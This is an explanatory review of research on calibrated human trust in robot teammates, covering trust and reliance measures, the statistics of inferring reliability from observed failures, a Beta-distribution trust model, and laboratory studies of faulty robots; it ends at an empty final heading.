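# Calibrated trust in robot teammates: how visible mistakes change perceived reliability and team performance

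## What calibrated trust means and how it is measured

Calibrated trust in a robot is trust that matches what the robot can do. It matters wherever people and robots share a job, because the robot will sometimes make mistakes and its human partner has to decide how much to let it work unsupervised.

In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people each worked beside a one-armed robot to fill the outline of a rocket, a turtle or a rabbit with seven flat pieces. The robot placed four pieces and the person placed three. In some rounds, the robot put a small triangle in the slot for the parallelogram. Moving the triangle takes a few seconds, but the person must then decide how closely to check the robot's later placements. Checking every placement would lose much of the benefit of the robot's help, but without any checks the next mistake would go unnoticed.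 A single mistake is also little evidence for that decision, since it could be a fluke or a sign that the robot gets every parallelogram wrong.

### Trust, reliance and reliability

Much of the field takes its definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on automation. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose.

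Reliance is the behaviour of following the robot's advice or leaving a task to it without stepping in. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the machine, and that intention leads to reliance only if circumstances allow. An operator can trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on.

Reliability, by contrast, is the share of attempts in which the robot does its task correctly, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. An arm that places 45 of 50 pieces correctly is 90 percent reliable. Perceived reliability is a person's estimate of that share.

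Cases involving older machines show what happens when trust does not match reliability. Lee and See recount how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty over-relied on the navigation system and failed to step in after it malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe paper mill operators who under-relied on automatic controllers, rejecting them and so losing much of the benefit.

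### The right level and the right occasions

Suppose the puzzle robot places 96 of every 100 squares correctly but only 40 of every 100 parallelograms, while the person places 90 of every 100 correctly with either shape. Over-reliance is relying on the robot where it is likely to be wrong. Someone who leaves 100 parallelograms to the robot ends up with 60 misplaced pieces, compared with 10 if they had placed them by hand. Under-reliance is refusing or overriding the robot where it is likely to be right. Someone who takes over 100 squares from the robot ends up with 10 misplaced pieces instead of 4, and does more work.

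Over 200 pieces, half of each shape, this robot has a reliability of 68 percent. A person could know that figure exactly and still divide the work badly:

| Who places the pieces | Squares misplaced | Parallelograms misplaced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot places everything | 4 | 60 | 64 |
| Person places everything | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| They alternate, whatever the shape | 7 | 35 | 42 |
| Robot places squares, person places parallelograms | 4 | 10 | 14 |

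The robot gets half the pieces whether the team alternates or divides them by shape. Alternating produces three times as many mistakes as dividing by shape, and is worse than not using the robot.

Calibration can mean having the right overall level of trust or being able to tell when trust is warranted. Lee and See use "calibration" only for the match between trust and capability. They use "resolution" for how finely trust separates different levels of capability, and "specificity" for whether trust is tied to particular functions and moments. Later usage is looser. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) treats calibration as whether people's judgments and behaviour track what a system can do under the conditions they actually encounter, which covers both senses.

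The distinction also clears up a contradiction in research on computer advice, which Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, pointed out. When a person with a program does worse than the program alone, the person seems to have relied on it too little. Yet when researchers traced the errors in such experiments, most of the loss came from people accepting wrong advice, which looks like relying too much. Guo and colleagues compare three scores. *R* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information as the participant, *B* is the participant's actual score, and *R*ᵐ is the best score anyone could reach while following the program exactly as often as the participant did. The total loss then splits in two:

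*R* − *B* = (*R* − *R*ᵐ) + (*R*ᵐ − *B*)

*R* − *R*ᵐ is the performance lost by following the program too often or too rarely, and *R*ᵐ − *B* is the performance lost by following it on the wrong occasions. In the puzzle, the person who alternates hands over half the pieces, which is the right share, so all 28 extra mistakes come from handing over the wrong ones.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments on AI advice and define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By this definition, a person who sensibly leaves the squares to a robot that gets 96 percent of them right still over-relies four times in a hundred. Judging reliance by what was likely at the time, rather than by the outcome, avoids blaming people for bad luck.

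### Kinds of failure

The kind of mistake a robot makes affects what people can learn from it. *REX* (2024) summarises several of the many classifications researchers have proposed. The most important distinction for trust is between performance failures, which are mistakes in the task itself, such as misplacing a triangle, and social failures, which are breaches of the manners of interaction, such as interrupting a partner. An interruption is weak evidence about how well a robot arm places triangles. If people rely on the arm less because of it, their trust may have become less accurate.

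Failures also differ in severity. In the Melbourne puzzle experiment, the arm sometimes froze for 15 seconds with a piece in its gripper, then carried on. At other times the gripper did not close fully, and the arm went through the whole motion of placing a piece it had never picked up. A freeze delays the team briefly, whereas a failed grasp leaves a hole in the puzzle until somebody fills it. Severity depends partly on the partner's judgment, and Tabatabaei and colleagues based their severity scores on participants' own rankings of the failures.

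The errors that occur inside a robot only partly overlap with the errors its users notice. *RFM-HRI* (2026), a dataset of failures by a medical robot that fetches items, distinguishes errors that originate inside the machine, such as a faulty sensor, from errors that the user experiences, which can occur while the hardware and software are working correctly. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (2025) makes much the same distinction, between departures from the robot's design and departures from what the user expects of it.

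People who judge a robot by watching it can count only the failures they notice. If a robot arm misplaces 10 of 50 pieces and its partner notices only 4 of these mistakes, the arm appears to be 92 percent reliable when it is actually 80 percent reliable. A partner can also underrate the robot by mistaking a planned pause for a breakdown. Unnoticed mistakes still leave pieces in the wrong place, so they can worsen the team's result without changing anyone's trust in the robot.

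People have to watch a robot to notice its mistakes. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (Campagna, Lagomarsino et al., 2025) draws on psychological work suggesting that people look at a thing for shorter periods as their confidence grows. If this also holds when people work with robots, those who trust a robot most will see the least of the evidence that could correct their trust.

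### What experiments measure

Questionnaire ratings are the most common outcome measure. Tabatabaei and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how reliable, consistent, competent and skilled the robot seemed. Other questionnaires cover liking or teammate-likeness, meaning how far a person sees a machine as a partner with its own role and good will rather than as a tool. Ratings are easy to collect and repeat, but there is no correct rating to compare them with. In the puzzle experiment, average trust was 6.66 after a first round without errors and 5.69 after the first failure, when the robot had made one programmed mistake in eight placements. We can't tell from the scale whether 5.69 is too much or too little trust for such a robot. A higher score isn't necessarily better, either. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 938 people about face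 recognition in policing and biometric payment systems, treats the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible warning of overtrust.

Researchers can check a person's estimate of a robot's reliability against the robot's true record. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) quotes one such item from a widely used scale, "What percent of the time was the robot reliable". People usually give these estimates after the session, however, so the estimates may not reflect a drop in trust that recovered halfway through. A person can also estimate the overall percentage accurately without knowing which placements to check.

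Behaviour is the third outcome. Researchers record whether people follow the machine's recommendations, hand it tasks they could do themselves, override it, or take longer to respond to it. They can also record whether people help it. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* (2023), a study from the Netherlands, looked at how willing people were to collaborate with a virtual robot that sometimes called for assistance as they moved boxes out of a house in an on-screen task.

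Behaviour needs interpretation, even though it looks more objective than a rating. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that agreement is not evidence of reliance, since a person who already had the same answer may have ignored the machine. Advice experiments therefore often have people answer first, see the machine's answer and then decide. The informative cases are those where the person's first answer differs from the machine's. Body movement is even harder to interpret. Campagna and colleagues note that some studies link shifting about near a robot with discomfort, while others find that people who lack confidence in the robot freeze and wait for it to finish. A few researchers add heart rate or skin measurements, though these may reflect stress more than trust.

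Finally, the joint task score measures what the team achieved. In the box-moving game, each correctly delivered box earned ten points, and five more if the team kept to the given order. An employer would care about this outcome most, but it is the least directly related to trust because it also depends on the robot's skill, the person's skill and how they divide the work.

### How the experiments are built

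Most of the evidence comes from comparing a faulty condition, in which the robot makes programmed errors, with a flawless one. Researchers either show each participant one version of the robot and compare the groups (a between-subjects design) or show every participant all versions (a within-subjects design). Of the 96 papers surveyed in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023), 49 used between-subjects designs, 25 used within-subjects designs and 22 mixed the two.

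People differ in how readily they trust machines before they have worked with one, so when a study compares small groups, a few wary participants can shift a group's average. Comparing each person's trust across conditions removes that problem. However, participants who have seen a robot drop a box will remember it in later conditions, so the order of the conditions matters, and repeated questions about trust can reveal what the experiment is about.

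The box-moving experiment used a mixed design, which avoids some of these problems. All 54 participants played two games and filled in a questionnaire after each. The robot worked for everyone in the first game, then failed in the second for 27 of them. If trust falls only in the group whose robot failed, practice and boredom are unlikely to explain the drop, because the other group had as much of both.

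Many experiments also depend on some concealment. In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person controls a robot that participants believe is autonomous, so researchers can test abilities the robot lacks and show everyone the same mistake at the same moment. Tabatabaei and colleagues used a partial version. They told participants that the robot was autonomous, and the arm did locate and grip the pieces by itself, but an experimenter in the next room monitored it and told it which piece to place and when. Scripted mistakes can make calibration harder to study, though. Real robots tend to fail for reasons a partner can learn, such as poor light or an awkward shape. If a scripted mistake comes with no such cue, participants can't tell when the robot is likely to fail, and researchers can test only their overall level of trust.

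Calibration is harder to measure than trust. The usual test, as *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes it, is to vary how trustworthy a machine is and see whether people's reliance on it changes too. Wischnewski and colleagues found that researchers most often compare trust ratings between groups, such as groups whose machines are right 60, 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. Participants could rank those machines correctly and still overestimate them all. Correlating trust with reliability has a similar problem, because a person's trust can rise and fall at the right times but by far too much. Eighteen of the 96 papers instead compared behaviour with an ideal. In one, people searched images for dangerous vehicles and could pass images to an automated aid; in one condition, passing on 18 counted as over-trust and passing on only 10 as under-trust. This method comes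 closest to the definition of calibration, but people also hand work to a machine because they are tired, not only because they trust it.

### Why the outcomes can disagree

People's trust ratings can fall without their reliance falling. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust and reliance and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. When experimenters raised a machine's reliability, trust ratings rose twice as fast as use of the machine.

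Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, found a similar gap between trust and use among 17 military aviators who handled four simulated tasks at once with automation that was 70 or 90 percent reliable. The aviators' trust ratings did not predict how much they used the automation, but the type of task and their workload did. Busier aviators were more likely to accept a prompt to switch it on. Seventeen people are too few for the missing correlation to prove much by itself, but it fits what Patton and Wickens found across many studies.

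Trust can show in people's behaviour only when the task gives them a choice. In the box-moving game, a person carrying a medium box alone moves thirty times more slowly than usual, and a heavy box needs two carriers. A participant who has lost all trust in the robot may still call it over to help with a heavy box, because the alternative is to leave the box where it is.

Relying less on the robot can raise or lower the task score, depending on which work the person takes back. In the invented puzzle, the robot misplaces 64 of 200 pieces when it works alone. If a partner loses trust and takes over the parallelograms, the total number of misplaced pieces falls to 14, but if the partner loses just as much trust and takes over the squares, it rises to 70.

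## How well people can infer a robot's reliability from watching it

People usually learn how reliable a robot is by watching it succeed and fail. They quickly notice when a robot fails often, but a reliable robot is harder to judge because its failures are rare and most short stretches of work contain none. This limits even a perfectly attentive observer. People can also make errors, such as giving one failure too much weight or making up their minds too early.

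### How long it takes to see a failure

In November 2026, Google DeepMind described a factory trial when it introduced its newest model for controlling robots (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). Humanoid robots on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany picked up loose metal brackets and placed them in the right containers with a 96 percent success rate, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

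Suppose a technician watches such a robot, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.96 whatever happened before. The chance of two successes in a row is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 0.92. For a robot with reliability *r*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *r*ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − *r*ⁿ

For that chance to reach 95 percent, *r*ⁿ has to fall to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

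*n* = ln 0.05 / ln *r*

With *r* = 0.96, this is −2.996 / −0.0408 = 73.4, so the technician has to watch 74 attempts. At 99 percent reliability, the technician has to watch 299.

| Reliability | Tasks needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Chance that 20 tasks contain no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 9 | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 14 | 1% |
| 90% | 29 | 12% |
| 96% | 74 | 44% |
| 99% | 299 | 82% |
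| 99.9% | 2,995 | 98% |

A record of 20 tasks without a mistake is compatible with failure rates up to about 14 percent, by the usual 95 percent standard. If a robot's failure rate is *p*, its chance of completing 20 tasks without a mistake is (1 − *p*)²⁰. This chance is 0.05, or one in twenty, when *p* is about 0.14. For longer faultless runs of *n* tasks, the limit is approximately 3/*n*, or about 3 percent after 100 tasks.

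Seeing a failure also leaves a robot's reliability uncertain. In the Melbourne puzzle experiment, trust fell after the robot made one mistake in eight placements. The standard 95 percent interval for its failure rate then runs from 0.3 percent to 53 percent, so participants could not tell from those placements whether the robot was nearly perfect or failed more than half the time.

A published success rate has the same weakness if the number of attempts is unknown. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 pointed out in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that Google had not disclosed the number of attempts in the Mercedes-Benz trial. If the robots succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, their true reliability could be from about 80 to 99.9 percent. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, the range would narrow to about 95 to 97 percent.

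Short records also make it hard to compare robots. If one robot is 90 percent reliable and another is 80 percent reliable, and each does 20 tasks, the less reliable robot will make no more mistakes than the other about one time in four. Someone who chooses a partner on that evidence will sometimes pick the less reliable robot even if they reason well.

All these figures assume that every task is equally hard and that the observer notices every failure. An observer deciding which tasks to leave to the robot needs a separate record for each kind of task. If the 20 faultless tasks were ten squares and ten parallelograms, the upper limit on the failure rate for each shape would be 26 percent rather than 14. An observer who misses some failures also has to watch for longer. If the technician notices only four failures in ten, a 96 percent reliable robot appears to fail on 1.6 percent of its tasks,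 and the technician would need to watch 186 tasks to have a 95 percent chance of noticing a failure.

### A model of how trust follows the record

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a simple model of how a person's trust changes with each success or failure. It keeps two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones. The starting totals stand for what the person expects before working with the robot. Each success adds a weight *w*ˢ to α, and each failure adds a weight *w*ᶠ to β. Predicted trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

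α / (α + β)

The two totals define a Beta distribution, a curve over the values between 0 and 1. The formula gives its mean, and the curve generally narrows as experience accumulates. With both weights set to 1, this is also a textbook way to estimate a success rate from a record, so it can serve as a standard for people's estimates.

A person who starts with totals of 8 for successes and 2 for failures has a trust of 0.80. The robot then succeeds nine times and fails once. With equal weights, the totals become 17 and 3, and trust rises to 17/20, or 0.85. If a failure counts four times as much as a success, the totals become 17 and 6, and trust falls to 17/23, or 0.74. Two people who weight failures differently can therefore watch the same ten tasks and change their trust in opposite directions.

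The weights also affect how long recovery takes. If the robot fails on the very first task, trust drops from 0.80 to 0.73 with equal weights and returns to 0.80 after four successes. If the failure counts four times as much as a success, trust drops to 0.57 and takes 16 successes to recover. A failure lowers trust less when the person has already seen many successes. After 40 straight successes, the same person's trust is 0.96, and a failure that counts four times lowers it only to 0.89.

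Over a very long record the starting totals stop mattering, and trust settles at

*r**w*ˢ / (*r**w*ˢ + (1 − *r*)*w*ᶠ)

If successes and failures carry equal weight, trust settles at the robot's actual reliability. If failures count four times as much as successes, trust settles at 0.69 for a robot that is 90 percent reliable and at 0.86 for one that is 96 percent reliable. Watching the robot for longer doesn't close that gap. The 0.69 figure is wrong as an estimate of how often the robot succeeds, but it may be reasonable as a level of trust, since a person who loses more from one bad placement than they gain from one good one has a reason to give failures extra weight.

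Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people in a simulated surveillance mission. Participants steered four drones with a joystick and searched the drones' images for threats, with help from an automatic detector that was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. They could see only one task's display at a time, so checking the detector took attention away from steering. They reported their trust in the detector after each of 100 trials. For most participants, the detector's failures affected trust more than its successes did.

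The model's typical error in predicting reported trust was 0.072 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. But it learned each person's weights from their first ten trials and then received a new trust report every ten trials. When reports came only every 25 trials, the typical error rose to 0.085.

Some participants did not fit the model. Guo and Yang call one group "oscillators" because their trust swung widely throughout. Another group, the "disbelievers", reported constantly low trust, and four of the 39 participants almost always gave very low ratings. An average over all 39 would hide that the detector's record barely affected these people's trust.

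The model also assumes that the robot's reliability stays constant and that the person learns the outcome of each task immediately. The second assumption can fail, as in Guo and Yang's example of a household robot that reminds an elderly person of a medical appointment. The reminder seems successful until the person arrives at the doctor's office and learns that the doctor had rescheduled. The model doesn't account for the order of events, so an early failure and a late one result in the same final trust. It also leaves out the effect of what a robot says after repeated failures.

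Giving a robot's failures more weight than its successes doesn't necessarily leave people with too little trust in the long run. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, simulated teams in which a failure changed trust more than a success did. Over time the successes still outweighed the failures, partly because the simulation allowed for trust repair. Trust was highest in the scenario with an unreliable robot, although the team succeeded at only 33 percent of its tasks. The study had no human participants, so it shows only that over-trust is possible in principle even when failures are weighted heavily.

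People can also learn from each other's experience. *TIP* (2023) extends the Beta model to teams in which a person adjusts their trust in a robot after hearing how much a colleague trusts it, assuming the colleague reports this truthfully. Pooling records could help a lot when failures are rare. If four technicians each watch 20 separate attempts by a robot that is 96 percent reliable, there is a better than 95 percent chance that at least one of them sees it fail.

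### How long one error stays with people

Wright, Chen and Lakhmani studied how people's estimates of a robot's reliability change after it makes a mistake and then works without further errors. The Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) describes the experiment. Participants monitored simulated squads of soldiers crossing a training course with a small ground robot, and evaluated the robot. The soldiers always responded correctly to events along the way, but the robot sometimes misunderstood the situation and did the wrong thing.

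The researchers also varied how much the robot explained. It always gave its actions, the reasons for them and the expected outcome, and in some trials it also gave the logic behind its decisions. If an error worries people mainly because they can't see what caused it, this extra information should have reduced the error's effect.

Participants who saw the robot make an error rated its reliability lower afterwards, whether or not they could follow its logic. Their ratings slowly improved as long as the robot made no more errors, but they remained less confident in those ratings for the rest of the trials than participants who had never seen an error. Those who saw an error also trusted the robot less and rated it less likeable, intelligent and safe. Extra information about the robot's logic raised trust, but only when the robot was collecting or filtering information.

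The laboratory's summary omits the sample size and the number of error-free trials the recovery took, so it is hard to tell whether "slowly" means too slowly. Some lasting difference is reasonable, since a robot that has failed once is probably a little worse than one with a clean record. In the Beta model with equal weights and starting totals of 8 and 2, a person who sees 30 successes estimates reliability at 95 percent, while someone who sees one failure and 29 successes estimates it at 92.5 percent. The gap shrinks as the record grows, but it never quite disappears.

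The drop in confidence may also be reasonable. In the same example, the curve has a standard deviation of 0.065 after ten successes and 0.078 after nine successes and a failure, so the person who saw the failure has a wider range of plausible success rates to consider. Low confidence can even be useful if it leads someone to keep checking. The group that had seen no errors felt surer of their ratings but may have had more reason to worry, because a short clean record is consistent with many failure rates.

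### Noticing that reliability has changed

A robot can also become more or less reliable while someone works with it, for example after a software update or as its gripper wears out. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) used virtual reality to study how well people detect and understand such changes as a simulated robot performs a series of tasks. Participants judged the robot's reliability before they had enough evidence to be confident in their judgments. They also behaved differently from what one would expect given the probabilities of the outcomes.

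To see how much evidence a careful observer would need, suppose a robot has been 90 percent reliable and may have dropped to 70 percent, and its partner considers both equally likely. A failure is three times as likely if the drop has happened, so each failure triples the odds of a drop. Each success multiplies those odds by 70/90, or about 0.78. To be 95 percent sure of a drop, the partner needs odds of 19 to 1, which takes about 20 tasks on average if the robot has become less reliable. For a smaller drop, from 96 to 90 percent, it takes nearly 90 tasks. In real work it takes longer, because the partner doesn't know when the change happened or how large it was.

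A streak of failures can shift the odds quickly. Two in a row make them 9 to 1, and three make them 27 to 1. Streaks are also easy to notice, which may help explain why people judge early. But they also occur by chance, and a partner who watches for them over hundreds of tasks will eventually see one from a robot that hasn't changed.

Judging a robot before the evidence is conclusive is sometimes reasonable. If a check takes three seconds and a missed fault ruins an assembly, it makes sense to start checking after one or two failures. Early judgments do more harm when they cut off further evidence. A partner who permanently takes a task away from the robot after two unlucky failures will never see the successes that could have corrected the decision. Similarly, someone who stops watching because the first 20 tasks went well may miss later failures that would show the robot is less reliable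 than it seemed.

### Whether a less reliable robot is easier to judge

If rare failures make a robot hard to judge, a robot that fails more often might be easier to work with in one respect. Rodriguez (2023), in *"Good Enough" Agents*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Illinois, explored this in a study of 119 people who made decisions with a simulated robot. Rodriguez varied the robot's reliability and how it appeared to participants. The task came from signal detection theory, which studies how well people or machines tell a signal from noise and distinguishes misses from false alarms.

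Rodriguez concluded that lower reliability can help people calibrate their trust because it lets them recognise several erroneous cues. Giving the robot a body was associated with higher self-reported trust and higher perceived workload. So people's trust can respond to a robot's form, which is little help in predicting how often it will be wrong.

Two earlier studies in the thesis, with 526 and 529 participants, found a similar pattern in on-screen recommendation systems. Explanations and user controls, which designers often add to increase trust, could lead to over-trust. Less reliable recommendations reduced that effect by giving people more opportunity to use their own judgment.

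Frequent errors help people learn when a robot fails more than they help them learn how often it fails. In 20 tasks, a 70 percent reliable robot fails six times on average, while a 96 percent reliable one fails less than once. A partner who sees six failures has a chance to notice what the failures have in common. But the overall success rate is harder to estimate for the less reliable robot. After 20 tasks, the standard error of the estimate is about 10 percentage points at 70 percent reliability and about 4 at 96 percent.

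Learning a robot's reliability from its mistakes also harms the team's work. The 70 percent reliable robot makes 26 more mistakes in every 100 tasks than the 96 percent reliable one, and the team performs better with it only if the partner catches many of them. Designers have tried less harmful ways to convey reliability, such as having the robot display its confidence level.

### What a single success shows

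In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how unreliable a system can be despite a single success, using language models instead of robots. Their test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. Eighteen models answered every question six times.

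The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then estimated how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each. The same five models averaged 86 percent on this measure.

Under the stricter measure, even an occasional mistake lowers the score sharply. For example, a model might answer each of a family's four questions six times and get 23 of the 24 answers right, or 96 percent. Each question's score is the probability that four answers drawn at random from its six are all correct. Three of the questions score 1. The fourth has one wrong answer, which a draw of four leaves out only one time in three, so it scores one third. The family's score is the product of the four scores, which is also one third.

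Even so, 86 percent is higher than it would be if the mistakes were spread evenly across the questions. A model with an independent 97 percent chance of success on each attempt would get 16 in a row right only 61 percent of the time. The best models' mistakes must therefore be concentrated in some families. Across the models tested, visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Someone who knew that could predict failures far better than someone who knew only the overall score.

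Each of the five best models gave at least one correct answer in every family, including the families it often got wrong, so a single success would not reveal a model's weak families. A person who saw the model answer one question correctly would learn that it can answer that question, but not whether it will do so next time or after a small change in the picture.

The figures probably overstate how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong. Individual people answered 91 percent of the original questions correctly. No one answered the same question twice, so people's consistency can't be compared with the models'.

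A robot that usually succeeds at a single step can still fail often at a job with several steps. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports a 96 percent success rate for pick-and-pack operations in the Mercedes-Benz trial. If each operation handles one bracket and failures are independent, the robot would fill a ten-bracket container correctly only 66 percent of the time.

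A demonstration of a robot placing one bracket correctly is even weaker evidence. By the same 95 percent standard, one success is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95 percent. Ten successes in a row lower that limit to 26 percent. Moving the brackets a little between attempts would also show whether the robot can handle small changes.

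## Laboratory comparisons of flawless and faulty robots

The best-known experiments comparing flawless and faulty robots date from 2015 to 2019. They used slow robots, often controlled by hidden operators, that were far less capable than today's. Their results seem to conflict. Mistakes lowered trust in some experiments but not in others, hardly changed what people did, and sometimes made people like the robot more.

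### Trust ratings

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) compared a correct and a faulty version of a home companion robot. The same team's *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015) describes the set-up. Forty people came one at a time to a house at the University of Hertfordshire, supposedly to make lunch with a friend. The friend was out, and the robot received them instead. The faulty version sometimes carried out a visitor's selection incorrectly and sometimes drove the wrong way. Visitors rated it significantly less reliable and less trustworthy than the correct version.

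The first of two experiments in *On the Impact of Different Types of Errors on Trust* (Flook, Shrinah and colleagues, 2019) shows the size of such a drop more clearly. A hundred adults each built a toy car from plastic nuts and bolts. TIAGo, a wheeled robot with one arm, gave them eleven instructions and pointed at the parts. It made no mistakes with 34 people. With another 33, it knocked parts off the table, which the researchers call a technical failure. With the remaining 33, it made a decision-level error by giving a wrong first instruction, which made the last step impossible.

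Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the robot from 0 to 10. The 66 people who had seen a mistake gave lower ratings than the 34 who hadn't (*p* = 0.03; a gap at least this large would arise about three times in a hundred if mistakes made no difference). If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who met the flawless robot gives the higher rating 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. By the usual conventions the effect is about medium, or roughly half a standard deviation, although Flook and colleagues call it large.

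The researchers had expected people to forgive the technical failure more easily than the wrong instruction, because it would seem less serious and easier to fix. A wrong instruction might also matter more because giving instructions was TIAGo's job. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two kinds of error (*p* = 0.63). However, with groups of 33, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.7 standard deviations, which is more than the whole effect of making a mistake. It therefore can't rule out that the kind of error affects trust.

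In *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker*, Sarkar, Araiza-Illan and Eder (2017) used a similar toy car and found that faults had no significant effect on trust. Baxter, a two-armed factory robot, handed over parts and showed instructions on a screen. Participants had to work as fast as possible, first assembling the car and then taking it apart from memory. Eight people worked with a Baxter that missed a part, gave wrong instructions or did both, and then apologised. Ten worked with a Baxter without programmed faults. The two groups did not differ significantly in how trustworthy, competent, likeable, intelligent or safe they found the robot.

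Half of all participants struggled with the car and needed help from an operator. The robot's mistakes had no significant effect on whether they needed help either, although the result was close to the threshold (χ² = 3.6, with 3.84 required for significance).

Five of the ten people who worked with the flawless Baxter reported at least one fault, as did seven of the eight who worked with a faulty one. Comparing the groups by what the robot actually did will therefore understate the effect of noticing a mistake. Perceived reliability was too low for the five people who reported faults in the flawless robot, which had done everything it was programmed to do.

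### Liking and the pratfall effect

Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues, in *To Err is Robot* (2017), found that people liked a robot more when it made mistakes. Their 45 participants were mostly students who had not worked with robots before. Each spent about 12 minutes with NAO, a small humanoid robot that a hidden researcher controlled. NAO interviewed them about robots, then gave them ten tasks with LEGO bricks, such as building a tower.

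For 21 of the participants, NAO made eight mistakes. Four were social failures. NAO twice fell silent for 15 seconds, once cut the person off after 2.5 seconds, and once told the person to throw three blocks on the floor. The other four looked like technical faults. NAO broke off in the middle of a word, repeated a sentence six times, got stuck on the word "yellow", and repeatedly failed to grasp a board that the participant held out.

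The faulty NAO received an average liking score of 4.30 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.93 for the flawless one (*p* = 0.044). Ratings of intelligence were almost equal, at 3.33 and 3.23. Mirnig and colleagues suggest that the errors did not affect the intelligence ratings because the errors had little to do with the task. They contrast their result with an experiment by Ragni and colleagues (2016), in which a robot competed against people at reasoning and memory tasks and made its mistakes in those tasks. People rated that robot less intelligent, competent and reliable when it erred, but enjoyed the interaction more.

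Mirnig and colleagues attribute the extra liking to the pratfall effect, in which a mistake can make a person more attractive to others. The psychologist Elliot Aronson and colleagues described the effect in 1966. The usual explanation is that very capable people seem superhuman and distant, and a blunder makes them seem more human. If people expect robots to be perfect because the media present them that way, a mistake might do the same for a robot.

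This explanation requires the robot to seem superior before it errs, which is doubtful here. Before any mistakes, NAO asked participants which three properties came to mind when they thought of robots. Three people called robots intelligent and three called them precise or reliable, while 24 used technical words such as "mechanical". Participants rated the flawless NAO's intelligence at 3.23 out of 5, which doesn't suggest they saw it as superhuman either.

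The mistakes also have to make the robot seem more human, but most of the results point the other way. The faulty NAO scored 1.97 for human-likeness and the flawless one 2.33, though chance could explain that gap (*p* = 0.109). In the second experiment by Flook and colleagues, 60 people met Pepper, a larger humanoid robot, which either made no mistake, knocked over a pile of items, or got the experimenter's gender wrong. Both mistakes made Pepper seem significantly less human-like. In 2013, however, Salem and colleagues found that a humanoid robot seemed both more human-like and more likeable when its gestures didn't match its words.

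A proper test of the pratfall effect would vary how capable the robot seemed at first, because the effect should help an impressive robot more than a mediocre one. Mirnig and colleagues did not vary this, and their data suggest a simpler explanation, that the mistakes were funny. In the 19 sessions with usable video, participants smiled or laughed 59 times in response to errors. When asked later about the mistakes, ten people mentioned positive feelings and seven mentioned negative ones. One said it would have been scary if everything had gone smoothly, because the robot would have been too human-like.

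The liking result needs some caution because Mirnig and colleagues compared the groups on three ratings of the robot. With three independent tests at the 5 percent level, there is a 14 percent chance of at least one false positive, and *p* = 0.044 would not be significant after the standard correction for multiple tests. However, they had predicted the result, which counts in its favour. Flook and colleagues partly reproduced it, since people liked TIAGo more when it knocked parts off the table than when it made no mistakes (*p* = 0.046). They found no such difference for Pepper, and Sarkar and colleagues found none for Baxter.

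In *Believing in BERT*, Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues (2016) tested whether expressive communication could make up for a robot's errors. BERT2, a humanoid robot, passed people eggs, salt and oil for an omelette. One version worked silently and made no mistakes. Two others dropped a polystyrene egg and then tried to make amends, and one of these also talked to the participant and apologised. The talking version took 50 percent longer than the flawless one, but 15 of 21 people preferred it, as Gizmodo Australia reported.

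The preferred robot dropped an egg, but it also talked and worked more slowly than the flawless one, so the result does not show that people prefer a robot that makes mistakes. People may have liked the conversation enough to tolerate the dropped egg. Some said the efficient robot made them feel rushed, so the talking robot's slower pace may also have helped.

That robot also asked people at the end whether it had done a good job, and the researchers observed that people might lie to avoid hurting its feelings. Such politeness could also have affected the preferences people stated. Expressiveness is also not always an advantage. In a more recent experiment with Pepper, described in IMPO's *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says*, expressiveness made errors look like bad manners.

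### Compliance with odd requests

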